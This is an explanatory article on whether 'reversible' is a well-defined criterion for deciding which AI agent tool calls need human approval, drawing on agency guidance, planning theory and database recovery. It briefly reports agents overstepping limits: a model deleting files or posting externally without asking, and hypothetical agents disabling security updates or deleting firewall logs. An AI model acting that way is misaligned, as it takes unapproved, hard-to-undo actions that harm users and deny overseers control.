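# Whether the reversibility of an AI agent's action is well defined

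## Why permission might depend on whether an action can be undone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments. Organisations already use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. Because agents make mistakes, whoever deploys one has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. Under one popular rule, based on reversibility, the agent may go ahead if someone can undo the action and must ask first if nobody can. The rule depends on what "can undo" means, and the phrase may not have one precise meaning.

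### What happens when an agent calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. Tools let that text affect the world. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the examples of writing to files and databases, controlling devices and performing transactions. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with given arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a project folder. The model lists the files, chooses an old draft to delete, and produces a tool call containing the name of a deletion tool and the draft's path. The draft is unchanged until a surrounding program, which engineers call the client, receives the call and runs the tool.

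Before the client runs a tool, it can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. This decision is called authorization. Most permission systems authorize each call separately, so tidying one large folder may involve dozens of authorizations.

A reversibility rule applies at this point. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a working version. The software assigns each call a class by checking the tool's name and arguments against a registry of ratings, which people drew up beforehand with AI assistance. A gate then applies the deployer's policy for that class. For the old draft, the gate would prompt the user for approval, because deletion destroys the file unless a copy has been saved.

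A tool call's arguments matter as much as the tool's name. A file-editing tool in preview mode shows a proposed change but leaves the file alone, while the same tool without the preview option overwrites it. Waghmare and Sufi want any rule that relaxes a rating to recognise a specific harmless form of the call, not merely the absence of an alarming word. A database request that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can still trigger functions that do other things. Any call the software does not recognise gets the most restrictive class.

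By default, this gate never approves a call. It requests approval for calls in the higher classes. For other calls, it returns no decision and leaves the client's existing permissions in force, so an agent that could not open a folder before still cannot open it, even if opening it would be harmless.

### Why the rule appeals to people

The older way to limit a program is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should have only the permissions the task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing risks from agents, describe it as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus and add that an agent's permissions should change as its task changes.

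It is hard to list the permissions a task needs when the task is loosely defined. A payroll export reads one table and writes one file, so an administrator can list its permissions in a minute. Agents get looser tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal. It lists the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the features that set agents apart from ordinary language models. Minimising downtime surely requires permission to restart a service, and perhaps to edit configuration files, but it is less clear whether it requires control over updates. The agencies describe an agent that maximises uptime by disabling security updates, because updates force reboots. Nobody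 can list the necessary permissions without first deciding how the job should be done, and the user delegated the job partly to avoid making that decision.

Reversibility seems to avoid the problem because it looks like a property of the action itself, whatever the task. In another scenario from the same guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. To prevent this through least privilege, someone would have had to foresee that a patching agent doesn't need access to firewall logs. Under the reversibility rule, the gate only has to establish that nobody can recover the logs after deletion, and it can then stop the call without a definition of what patching involves.

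Human attention is also limited. IMDA regards continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale, and a person who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly and with less thought. If people can check only a few actions properly, it makes sense to reserve their attention for those whose mistakes they could not repair. Someone can review the log of the other actions later and reverse any mistakes.

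Proponents of this argument acknowledge that a reversible action can still do damage. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for an afternoon, an engineer can restore it with one command, but that afternoon's customers have gone elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even an action someone can compensate for may cause serious harm or affect people before the compensation arrives, and they do not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity.

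### Who uses the criterion

The idea that an AI agent should need more permission for actions that are harder to undo goes back to at least 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published that year by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives "an irreversible large financial transaction" as an example of a decision too important to delegate. It also says that actions people can review only after the fact "should be more easily reversible than those that require approval".

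Current government guidance bases human oversight partly on whether an action can be undone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call for human supervision "particularly where actions have high impact or are difficult to reverse", and advise organisations to carry out risk assessments that classify actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". IMDA wants human approval at checkpoints "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions".

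Developers have built the criterion into products and instructions. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon Web Services' advice for designers of AI features, states, "Permanent actions like deleting resources require additional confirmation since they can't be undone." Its example of a reversible action is adding a label to a server, which needs only a simple authorization. The user therefore authorizes both kinds of action, and permanence determines how much confirmation the product requires.

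Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* goes further and lets the agent take some actions without asking. It includes a sample instruction that developers can give to Claude, Anthropic's model. The instruction encourages "local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests" and tells the model to ask the user before actions that are "hard to reverse, affect shared systems, or could be destructive". Anthropic offers the text because Claude Opus 4.6 may otherwise delete files or post to external services without checking first.

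These wordings would sort some actions differently. For example, an agent might delete a spreadsheet that the IT department can recover from last night's backup after a phone call and a two-hour wait. The six agencies' wording would call for supervision because recovery is difficult, while IMDA's would let the agent proceed because the deletion is not irreversible, unless the stakes are high for some other reason. The guidance also differs on who should sort the actions. Under Anthropic's sample instruction, the developer supplies the criterion and some examples, and the model judges whether its next action fits them. The agencies want system designers or operators to determine when an action needs approval, and they say explicitly that the AI system should not decide this.

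### A five-level scale

The spreadsheet case is not clearly reversible or irreversible, and neither is a purchase that the shop will refund less a fee. Waghmare and Sufi replace the two-way split with five classes, R0 to R4, each with a recovery criterion and a suggested policy. The "acting principal" in the table is the person or account on whose authority the agent acts. Three of the examples involve Git, a program that keeps a history of changes to files.

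| Class | Name | Recovery criterion | Default policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing external changes, within the boundary that the rating declares | Act alone | Display the changes ready for saving in Git |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the acting principal can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Act, then notify | Save a set of changes to the Git history |
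| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask for each action | Take changes off Git's list of what to save next |
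| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Run a command that alters rows in a database |

Under "never act alone", a person can still explicitly authorize an R4 action. The gate's default settings are blunter than the suggested policies, prompting for authorization for every action rated R2 or higher. Of the 536 tools in the registry, 172 have a basic rating of R2 or higher, so about a third would trigger a prompt if judged by name alone. Waghmare and Sufi present these ratings as draft judgments and do not claim to have measured how often real actions turn out to be irreversible.

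A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, for a particular principal in a particular environment, so the class can change when the environment does. In the paper's file experiments, an edit counted as R1 if the system had already saved a copy, but defaulted to R4 and did not run if no copy was available.

R1 is the class that carries the most weight, because it is the only one in which an agent changes something and nobody has to approve it first. Waghmare and Sufi attach three conditions to it, which together define exact restoration, the return of the affected state to what it was before the action:

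- A complete record of the prior state exists, either in a version history that the principal can reach or in a copy that the system made before the action.
- The acting principal can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Rewriting a paragraph in a user's private notes meets all three conditions if the application keeps old versions. If an agent removes a colleague from a shared folder using an account that can remove members but not add them, an audit log records exactly who had access, so the first condition holds, but only an administrator can restore the membership. If the agent posts a wrong price on a public page, the user can restore the old price from the page's history in seconds, but a customer may already have ordered at the wrong one.

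Before a call is authorized, a client can check for a saved copy and check the account's permissions. But as the price example shows, it can only predict whether an outsider will see the change, because the change has not been made yet.

### What "well defined" would require

To be well defined, a permission rule must determine a single answer from the facts, someone must be able to know those facts before the action, and different assessors must reach the same answer. A rule can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and different failures need different fixes.

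A rule that depends on reversibility can leave a case undecided even when all the facts are known. Suppose a traveller buys a train ticket, knowing that the railway will cancel it and refund the price less a ten-euro fee. The word "reversible" does not settle whether a partial refund is enough. A better-drafted rule can settle this once somebody has stated what loss is acceptable. On the R0 to R4 scale, the purchase is R2 if the principal accepts a loss of ten euros.

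Closing a browser tab that contains a half-written message is reversible if the text comes back when the tab is reopened. That criterion is clear, but an agent may not know whether it is met. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box returned in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Editors that support formatting came back empty in all three. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab therefore can't tell whether the text will return. Rewording the criterion would not help. The agent would need to look more closely at the page and the browser, or treat the action as irreversible until it knows more.

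Two careful people with the same information can disagree about whether moving a meeting in a shared calendar is reversible. One calls the move restorable because the agent can drag the entry back, while the other calls it irreversible because the calendar has emailed eight colleagues, some of whom have rearranged their day. Under Waghmare and Sufi's convention, when a notification is incidental to a change, the rating depends on whether the principal can reverse the change itself, whereas intentionally delivering content to outsiders is always rated R4. They concede that a reviewer who counts every notification may assign a higher class. Even under this convention, the two people could disagree, since telling colleagues the new time could be a side effect of moving the meeting or its purpose.

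## Deciding which state must be restored

Of the two people who disagreed about the calendar meeting, one wanted to restore the entry and the other wanted to restore their colleagues' plans for the day. They could agree on every fact and still disagree, because the question of whether an action can be undone has no answer until someone specifies what must be restored.

### If everything has to come back

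The strictest answer is that everything must be restored. Suppose an agent renames a file and changes the name back a minute later. The system log now has two extra lines, a user who had the folder open remembers seeing a strange name, and a minute has passed. The minute can't be restored, so on this reading the renaming was irreversible. So is every other action, even opening a file to read it, because every action takes time. A gate that required approval for irreversible actions would therefore require it for every call, and the rule would not distinguish between actions.

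Writers on environmental policy faced this difficulty before anyone had to write rules for AI agents, because treaties and statutes single out irreversible damage. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that in one sense the word is no help, because time is linear and every loss is therefore irreversible. If a couple spends July in Greece, they can never spend that July anywhere else. Inaction is irreversible in this sense too. If a government delays an oil project for five years, people permanently lose the chance to use its oil in those years. An agent that waits all weekend for approval loses the weekend, so the strict reading doesn't favour caution. *Irreversible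 loss* (2022), a chapter on what people owe to future generations, states the objection as the claim that all processes are irreversible and the notion is "therefore empty".

Pols and Romijn (2017) point out in *Evaluating irreversible social harms* that in one sense no change is irreversible, since people could in principle undo its effects given enough time, energy and resources. They therefore ask whether a particular party can reverse the change, which makes the answer depend on that party's resources and values. But someone still has to decide which state that party must restore.

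According to Sunstein, whether an act is reversible depends on how people describe it. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, a later government can remove the road, but the land can't be used for anything else that May. The decision is therefore reversible if described as "having a road here" but irreversible if described as "using this land for a road in May". Any act becomes irreversible if the description is narrow enough. An engineer could log a tool call as "file renamed", which can be undone, or as "file renamed at 14:02 while a user was looking", which can't.

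According to Sunstein, environmentalists who worry about irreversibility mean a large, lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein finds two useful ideas behind the word. The first comes from economics, where an irreversible choice is one whose costs nobody can recover, so it closes off options that might have been valuable once more information arrived. The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns losses, such as the extinction of a species, for which money or a substitute is the wrong kind of compensation. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if something can be done but "it is not enough". Whether a loss is irreparable can therefore depend on what somebody considers sufficient, as well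 as on what is possible.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each only describes or partly evaluates. The thermodynamic sense is the closest to the strict reading. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, note that physicists use the word neutrally and regard complete reversibility as unattainable in the real world. They conclude that among environmental scientists "irreversible" has become a thick concept, the philosophers' term for one that describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" does. They read 996 articles in full and found 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive role in the research. About three-quarters of those 91 gave no definition. Scientists within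 one field can often rely on colleagues to guess the intended sense, but whoever writes a rule for software to classify tool calls has to state it explicitly.

### A definition from automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its researchers care about reversibility because an action that cannot be undone may leave the planner in a dead end. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) uses a definition from a framework that Morak, Chrpa, Faber and Fišer published in 2020. The definition takes four steps in STRIPS, a simple notation for planning problems.

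1. Write down a list of facts, each of which can be true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and anything missing from the list is not part of the state.
2. Describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before it can run), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If action *a* runs in state *s*, call the resulting state *a*[*s*].
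3. Choose a set *S* of starting states to consider.
4. Call *a* uniformly *S*-reversible if there is a single sequence of actions, π, such that from every state *s* in *S* where *a* can run, π can run in *a*[*s*] and π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

"Uniformly" means the same undo sequence must work from every starting state in the set *S*. In the strongest version, universal uniform reversibility, *S* contains every possible combination of facts. In weaker versions, *S* contains only states that satisfy a stated condition, or only states the planner can reach from a given starting point.

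The smallest example in the paper has one fact and two actions, one that makes the fact true and one that makes it false. Suppose the fact is that Ana can open a shared folder. "Remove Ana" takes away her access and can run only if she has it. "Share with Ana" gives her access and can run at any time. Removing Ana is universally uniformly reversible, because she must have had access beforehand and sharing the folder restores it.

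Sharing the folder with Ana is not reversible. If she had no access before, undoing the sharing means removing her. If she already had access, the sharing changed nothing, and removing her would take away access she had all along. The folder looks the same afterwards in both cases, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the right starting state in each. Sharing becomes reversible if *S* contains only states in which Ana has no access. In practice, an agent that undoes its own grant of access by revoking it may lock out someone who has used the folder for years. A record of who had access beforehand would prevent this mistake, which is one reason to require a complete record of the prior state, as Waghmare and Sufi do for class R1.

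Suppose the list includes a second fact, that Ana can edit the files. Removing her takes away both abilities, but sharing the folder with her restores only her ability to open it. A third action, "allow editing", can restore her ability to edit. The table shows whether the removal, which was reversible when the list had only one fact, is still reversible.

| Facts on the list | Starting states considered | Does one sequence always undo "Remove Ana"? |
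|---|---|---|
| Ana can open the folder | All | Yes: share |
| Ana can open the folder; Ana can edit | All | No: sharing alone demotes an editor, and sharing plus "allow editing" promotes a viewer |
| The same two facts | Only those in which Ana can edit | Yes: share, then allow editing |
| The same two facts, and the log shows that someone removed Ana | All | No: no action deletes a log entry |

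All four rows have the same folder and the same removal, but the answer changes with the list of facts and the starting states. The triviality objection applies again in the last row because the list now contains something that always stays behind.

Faber and colleagues also use a general result that explains the pattern. An action can be universally uniformly reversible only if neither it nor its undo sequence involves any fact outside the action's own preconditions. A command that replaces a file's contents fails this test because undoing it involves the old contents. Those are not among its preconditions, since the command can run regardless of what the file contains. In practice, a saved copy avoids the problem. The single instruction "restore the saved copy" works whatever the file used to contain, provided the software made the copy just before the change.

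Once someone has fixed the facts, the actions and the starting states, the question has exactly one answer, so the definition meets the first condition for being well defined. Finding that answer can be laborious. Deciding universal uniform reversibility is NP-complete even when the length of the undo sequence is limited, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The definition doesn't help anyone decide that Ana's editing rights belong on the list of facts to restore and a line in the log does not. A person has to decide that based on what the folder is for and who would miss what.

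### Undoing an action and making up for it

Many useful actions have no exact inverse. Database engineers handle this with the saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga breaks a long job into short steps and pairs each step with a compensating one that runs if a later step fails. If software books a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel and the flight. The airline may still have kept a fee, and the hotel has a cancelled booking on file, so the earlier state has not been restored.

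Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, credit the saga as a forerunner of their classification of agent actions. They study what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is halfway through a task. How much of the change the agent can absorb depends on which of its completed steps it can undo. They split the state into the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the world outside. The computing and time already spent belong to neither part. Zhai and colleagues leave them out on purpose, on the ground that they are sunk costs and play no role in deciding what to roll back. That keeps the triviality objection out of their scheme. Their four classes are as follows:

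- **Idempotent.** The action does not change the outside world, as when an agent reads a file or queries a database.
- **Reversible.** A second action exists that exactly cancels the first, so that doing both is the same as doing neither. Their examples are creating and deleting a file, and setting and unsetting a flag (a simple on/off marker).
- **Compensable.** No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves the world "in a state acceptable under the new specification". An agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
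- **Irreversible.** No compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Zhai and colleagues give a formula for each of the first two classes, but neither formula is sufficient on its own. The one for idempotent actions requires that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a flag meets this requirement even though it changes the world, so the verbal condition is the one that matters. The formula for reversible actions has the same gap we saw with Ana's folder. If the flag was already set, setting it and then unsetting it leaves it unset, which is not how it started. Setting the flag belongs in the reversible class only if the agent knows that the flag was unset to begin with, and the definition leaves out starting states. Stating each condition in full would repair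 both formulas without requiring a value judgement.

The definitions of the other two classes contain words that no formula can replace. Somebody has to judge what is "acceptable", and the "new specification" is the user's revised request, which arrives after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent has booked a train to Paris and the traveller then decides to go to Lyon. If the traveller doesn't mind losing the cancellation fee, the booking was compensable. If the new instructions are to go to Lyon and recover every euro, no available compensation is acceptable, and the same booking was irreversible. The agent could not have known which when it bought the ticket. Zhai and colleagues say that they assign the classes according to the "algebraic structure" of an action's effect on the world, but that structure doesn't include the traveller's attitude to a fee. "Prohibitive" has the same problem,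 because somebody must decide how much is too much.

Zhai and colleagues labelled every simulated tool with its class before running their experiments. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method that used these classes to choose how far to roll back wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than starting over, with no statistically detectable loss of quality. These results support using correct labels, but the experiments didn't test whether two people would assign the same ones.

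A definition can be useful even if it contains an evaluative word. Waghmare and Sufi's class R2 also depends on acceptance, but only the principal's, so a deployer can ask the principal before the agent starts work. The answer may differ between principals, but each principal has one answer.

Whether a replacement restores what was lost depends on what people valued in the original. Pols and Romijn observe that someone who breaks your escargot tongs and buys you new ones has not strictly reversed the damage, though the new tongs do the same job and most people want nothing more from them. A community that has lost a sacred grove may reject a newly planted one because it valued that particular grove. If an agent deletes a spreadsheet and regenerates it from the same data, few people will care that the file is new. If it deletes the only scan of a handwritten letter and supplies a typed transcript,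 that will be enough for a reader who wanted the words but not for a historian who wanted to study the handwriting.

The choice of state also explains why the two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent message as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4 because they count the recipients' knowledge as part of the outcome, and a correction cannot remove that knowledge.

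### Experiments on Git and a database

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether named undo steps restore a state that they had specified. For Git, the state consisted of the latest saved version on the branch, the changes to save next (the staging area), the working files, and the markers Git keeps while merging two branches. They left out Git's internal record of past branch positions, among other things. For SQLite, a small database program, the state was the tables' structure and rows, but not the physical layout of the database file. These exclusions were necessary. For example, undoing a save in Git normally adds an entry to the internal record, so even a perfect undo would have failed if the state had included that record.

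They ran six unmodified tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, for a total of 32 observations. A complete repeat from a fresh start gave identical results. They chose the scenarios to probe particular claims about recovery, so the counts don't measure how often undo fails in ordinary use.

The undo worked in simple cases. After an ordinary save to the Git history, a soft reset, which moves the branch back without touching the working files, restored the measured state for both texts. Creating a simple table and then deleting it also left the database as it had been.

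In slightly less simple cases, differences remained. SQLite can number new rows automatically, and when a table uses one form of this feature, SQLite creates an internal table to store the last number used. For both texts, dropping the user's table left the internal table in place, empty. With Git, Waghmare and Sufi saved changes while a merge (the combining of two branches) was still pending and then ran the same soft reset. The branch, staging area and files came back, but the merge markers did not. In a third case, a file had one version in the staging area and a newer one on disk. After the agent removed the file from the staging area, adding it again staged the newer version, so the staging area no longer held the version its owner had chosen to save.

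All three count as failures if the restored state must exactly match the earlier one, but some matter much more than others. Hardly anyone would notice an empty internal table. The merge markers record which other branch the user is combining with this one. Without them, the files still look correct, but Git records the next save as an ordinary change, and the history no longer shows that the branches were merged.

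The published R1 rating for saving changes in Git relies on the soft reset, and Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the rating needs a condition about pending merges. They don't claim that every other way of undoing the save would fail. The leftover table, by contrast, supports their decision to rate table creation R2, as an action whose small residue a principal can accept. Both conclusions follow from their list of the state to be restored. If they had measured only the files and the branch, the Git undo would have passed.

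### When someone else has worked on the file

Every comparison so far has assumed that nothing else happens between the action and the undo. The planning definition makes the same assumption, since the undo sequence π starts from *a*[*s*], the state immediately after the action. But in an office, a colleague may open the document before the undo.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. They used four versions of a file, covering two character sets and two conventions for ending lines, and ran each through four scenarios under three recovery methods, for 48 observations. One scenario had no saved copy, and the edit did not run. In the other three, an agent edited the file, someone else then changed it or did not, and the recovery method ran. The first method wrote the whole saved copy back. The second did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise deferred,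 leaving the file alone. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. In every cell below, the outcome was the same for all four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Write back the whole copy | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
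| A colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Deferred; colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed; colleague's work kept |
| A colleague changed the same line | Colleague's work erased | Deferred; colleague's work kept | Deferred; colleague's work kept |

Of the three methods, writing back the whole copy did best at matching the earlier state. It restored the starting text byte for byte in every case, but in the lower two rows this destroyed the colleague's work.

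Comparing the final state with the starting state worked even less well for the database, where it passed a harmful recovery and failed a good one. In one scenario, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo dropped the table. The database matched its original state for both sample texts, but the new row was lost. In another scenario, the agent changed a value in one row and someone else then edited a different row. The undo restored the saved value in the agent's row and kept the other person's edit. Most people would want that, but because of that edit the database did not match its original state. When the later edit was to the agent's own row, the undo command left the newer value in place, because it applied only if the row still held the agent's value.

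The evidence is narrow. The later changes came one after another, never during the undo, and the files and tables were small samples made for the tests. Waghmare and Sufi also supplied the recovery methods, since their classifier neither makes backups nor merges files. Still, the dropped table is one counterexample, which is enough to show that a database can return to exactly its earlier state while somebody loses work.

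### Before the action, or as if it had never happened

Another option is to restore the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. If nobody else has changed the file and nothing else would have changed it, this is the earlier state. If a colleague has added a paragraph, it is the earlier file plus that paragraph, which is what the three-way merge produced.

Climate scientists have used both targets. Kim and colleagues (2022), in a definition collected by Buhr and colleagues, call the climate system reversible if it can return to its initial state. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) studied what happens if carbon emissions overshoot a target and people later remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air. They count an aspect of the climate as reversible if, after the overshoot, it is back within the normal variation of a reference case with no overshoot. The reference case may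 itself have warmed in the meantime.

Schwinger and colleagues could make that comparison because they used simulations and could run the case without the overshoot, but nobody can rerun a working week without the agent. Suppose an agent enters the wrong unit price in the first paragraph of a quotation, and a colleague then uses that price to calculate a total in the third paragraph. Because the two edits are in separate paragraphs, a three-way merge would restore the right price but keep the wrong total. The resulting document did not exist before the agent's edit and would not have existed without it. To produce the right document, the software would have to work out what the colleague would have written if the price had been correct. That is easy for a sum, but usually impossible for a paragraph of argument or a decision about whom to hire. The file experiments tested later edits on the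 same line as the agent's and in other paragraphs, but they did not test an edit in another paragraph that depended on the agent's mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a more modest target that a deployer can measure. A recovery test should check both that the mistaken effect is gone and that later legitimate changes survive. This is a better target than the earlier state, because the dropped table fails the test and the selective database update passes. It also doesn't require fully reconstructing what would have happened without the mistake, though a person may still have to look for later work that relied on it. The deployer must decide which changes count as legitimate, for instance whether a second agent's automatic edits do, but can settle that in advance.

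The target also affects what a gate has to establish before it lets an agent edit a file without approval. A saved copy is enough for a private draft that nobody else can change and that its owner leaves alone until the undo, because the two targets are then the same. With a shared document, the gate can't determine whether a colleague will edit it an hour later, so a saved copy alone doesn't justify an R1 rating. The deployer also needs an undo procedure that checks for later changes and hands the file to a person when it can't separate those changes from the agent's.

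## When undoing depends on other people and systems

When a colleague edits a shared document after an agent does, the deployer can at least repair the result, because the deployer controls the system the document is on. But many of an agent's actions change records that somebody else controls. If an agent books a hotel room, the booking is in the hotel's database, so the agent can only ask the hotel to cancel it. Whether the hotel agrees may depend on the rate, the date, or whether it has turned away another guest in the meantime. So even if two agents make identical tool calls, only one of the bookings may turn out to be reversible.

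Database engineers faced this problem decades before anyone connected a language model to a booking system.

### Actions that a database cannot undo

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, explained how a database can recover when a job fails partway through. A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. The moment at which they take effect is called the commit. If the job fails before then, the system aborts the transaction and removes whatever it had done so far. Gray sorted actions by what an abort requires:

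- **Unprotected.** Nobody needs to undo the action. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- **Protected.** The system can undo the action and must do so. Ordinary changes to database records belong here.
- **Real.** Once done, the action cannot be undone. Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and moving the wings of an aeroplane.

For a protected action, the system logs the old value so that it can restore it. Restoring an old value can't undo a real action, such as dispensing cash, so the system logs only what it intends to do and waits until the commit to do it. If a bank's computer crashes while checking a customer's balance, the cash is still in the machine. The system also numbers each delayed action so that it does not dispense the same cash twice when it restarts after a crash.

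Waiting protects the bank if the transaction fails, but not if it was a mistake. Gray lists the commit itself among the real actions, and says that afterwards people can change its effects only by running another transaction. His example is an employer who has underpaid someone and makes a second payment to cover the difference. The employer can do that alone, but if it had overpaid, it would need the employee to return the money or accept less next month.

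Gray thought his model broke down when a travel agency's customer cancelled a trip. The customer regards the whole trip as one transaction, but the airline regards its sale as complete and committed, so the agency cannot abort the sale and has to ask for a cancellation. Gray proposed a compensating transaction for each completed step, much the same remedy as the saga that Garcia-Molina and Salem described six years later. He added that the agency's system should log the details. If no automatic cancellation exists, the system could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

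An AI agent that books travel needs the same log. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, argues that an agent's outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, must remain traceable to the internal records that authorized them. The survey classified 435 works and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving an agent's information than on recovering from errors in it. This gap matters because an agent that loses a booking reference may be unable to cancel a room even if the hotel would have accepted the cancellation.

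### Where the outside world begins

A cash dispenser and an airline are both outside the database, but only the airline can help reverse a mistake. Researchers who study how groups of programs recover from crashes have explained what makes something "outside" in the relevant sense.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers programs that run on several computers and send each other messages. Each program saves its state periodically and, after a crash, restarts from a saved state. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a state saved before it sent the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. To make the two agree, B must also go back to a state before the message arrived. If B has since sent a message to program C, C must go back too. In the worst case, called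 the domino effect, every program returns to its starting point and loses all its work. Programs can avoid this by coordinating when they save their states.

That solution requires every program to take part. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover the notes it has handed to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues represent everything of this kind as a single "outside world process", which never fails, keeps no state, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. Before the system sends output to this process, it must make sure that after any later crash it could recover the state from which it sent the output. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Solving it delays the output, which has to wait until the system has saved enough information to recover that state.

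This definition counts a party as "outside" if it does not take part in the recovery, wherever it is. Elnozahy and colleagues adopt the definition to simplify their presentation, but it is too pessimistic for people and companies. A hotel keeps records and can cancel a booking. The eight colleagues who received notice of a moved meeting can move their other plans back if asked. But some of them may have rearranged meetings with further people, who would then have to change their plans too. This is the domino effect, except that a protocol can force program B to restart from an earlier state, while the person who moved the meeting can only ask the colleagues to change their plans back.

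The survey also gives a different target for recovery from the two considered so far, the earlier state and the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, the recovered state must be one that could have occurred without the crash, even if it never did, and it must be consistent with what the outside world has already seen. Suppose an agent emails a customer a quotation of 90 euros, and an administrator then restores that morning's copy of the sales database. The database matches its earlier state exactly, but the restoration fails to meet this target because the customer holds a quotation that the company has no record of.

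### When other people act before the undo

Gray also considered transactions that last for days or weeks, such as travel bookings, during which other people change the same records. He noted that for numbers, the log can record the difference the transaction made instead of the old and new values, so that undoing the transaction keeps other people's changes.

Suppose a shop has 40 kettles and an agent wrongly adds 10 to the stock count, making it 50. A warehouse worker then removes 5 broken ones, leaving 45. If the undo writes back the old value, the count becomes 40 and the worker's correction is lost. If the undo subtracts 10, the count becomes 35, which is right. Subtracting works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Gray said nobody knew how far this method could be extended.

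Correcting a wrong stock count does not undo the decisions people made because of it. If a shop's website showed 50 kettles when the shop had only 40, and customers bought 45 before anyone noticed, subtracting 10 gives a count of minus 5. The arithmetic is correct, but five customers have paid for kettles the shop doesn't have.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to deal with such decisions in an e-mail server. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly on Monday and notices on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the bad setting but would also lose two days of mail. Brown and Patterson's software instead works in three steps:

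1. **Rewind.** It restores the whole server to its state before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs changing.
3. **Replay.** It repeats everything that users and other mail servers have requested since Monday, this time on the repaired server.

The software can replay Monday and Tuesday because it records requests, such as "delete this message", and not just their results. But the replay may not match what users remember. A message someone read on Tuesday may be missing on Wednesday because the corrected filter has caught it.

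The software therefore compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces. It ignores differences in anything that nobody had seen, since these are usually benefits of the repair. If a message or folder that a user did see is now missing or different, the software usually adds a note to the mailbox with an explanation and an apology. If the faulty filter let through two unwanted messages and a user read only one of them, the administrator's repair removes both but fully undoes the delivery of only the unread one.

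Users may also have acted on what they read. Someone who deleted a message might have kept it if they had seen the version the replay produces. The software can't determine this, so it typically cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide.

People outside the organisation may also have reacted. If the faulty server rejected a message and told the sender, the replay must not deliver it, because the sender may have made other arrangements, such as telephoning. Brown and Patterson's solution is to tell the sender immediately that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying, and to delay the final rejection, typically for four hours. During that undo window, the administrator can correct the setting and deliver the message normally.

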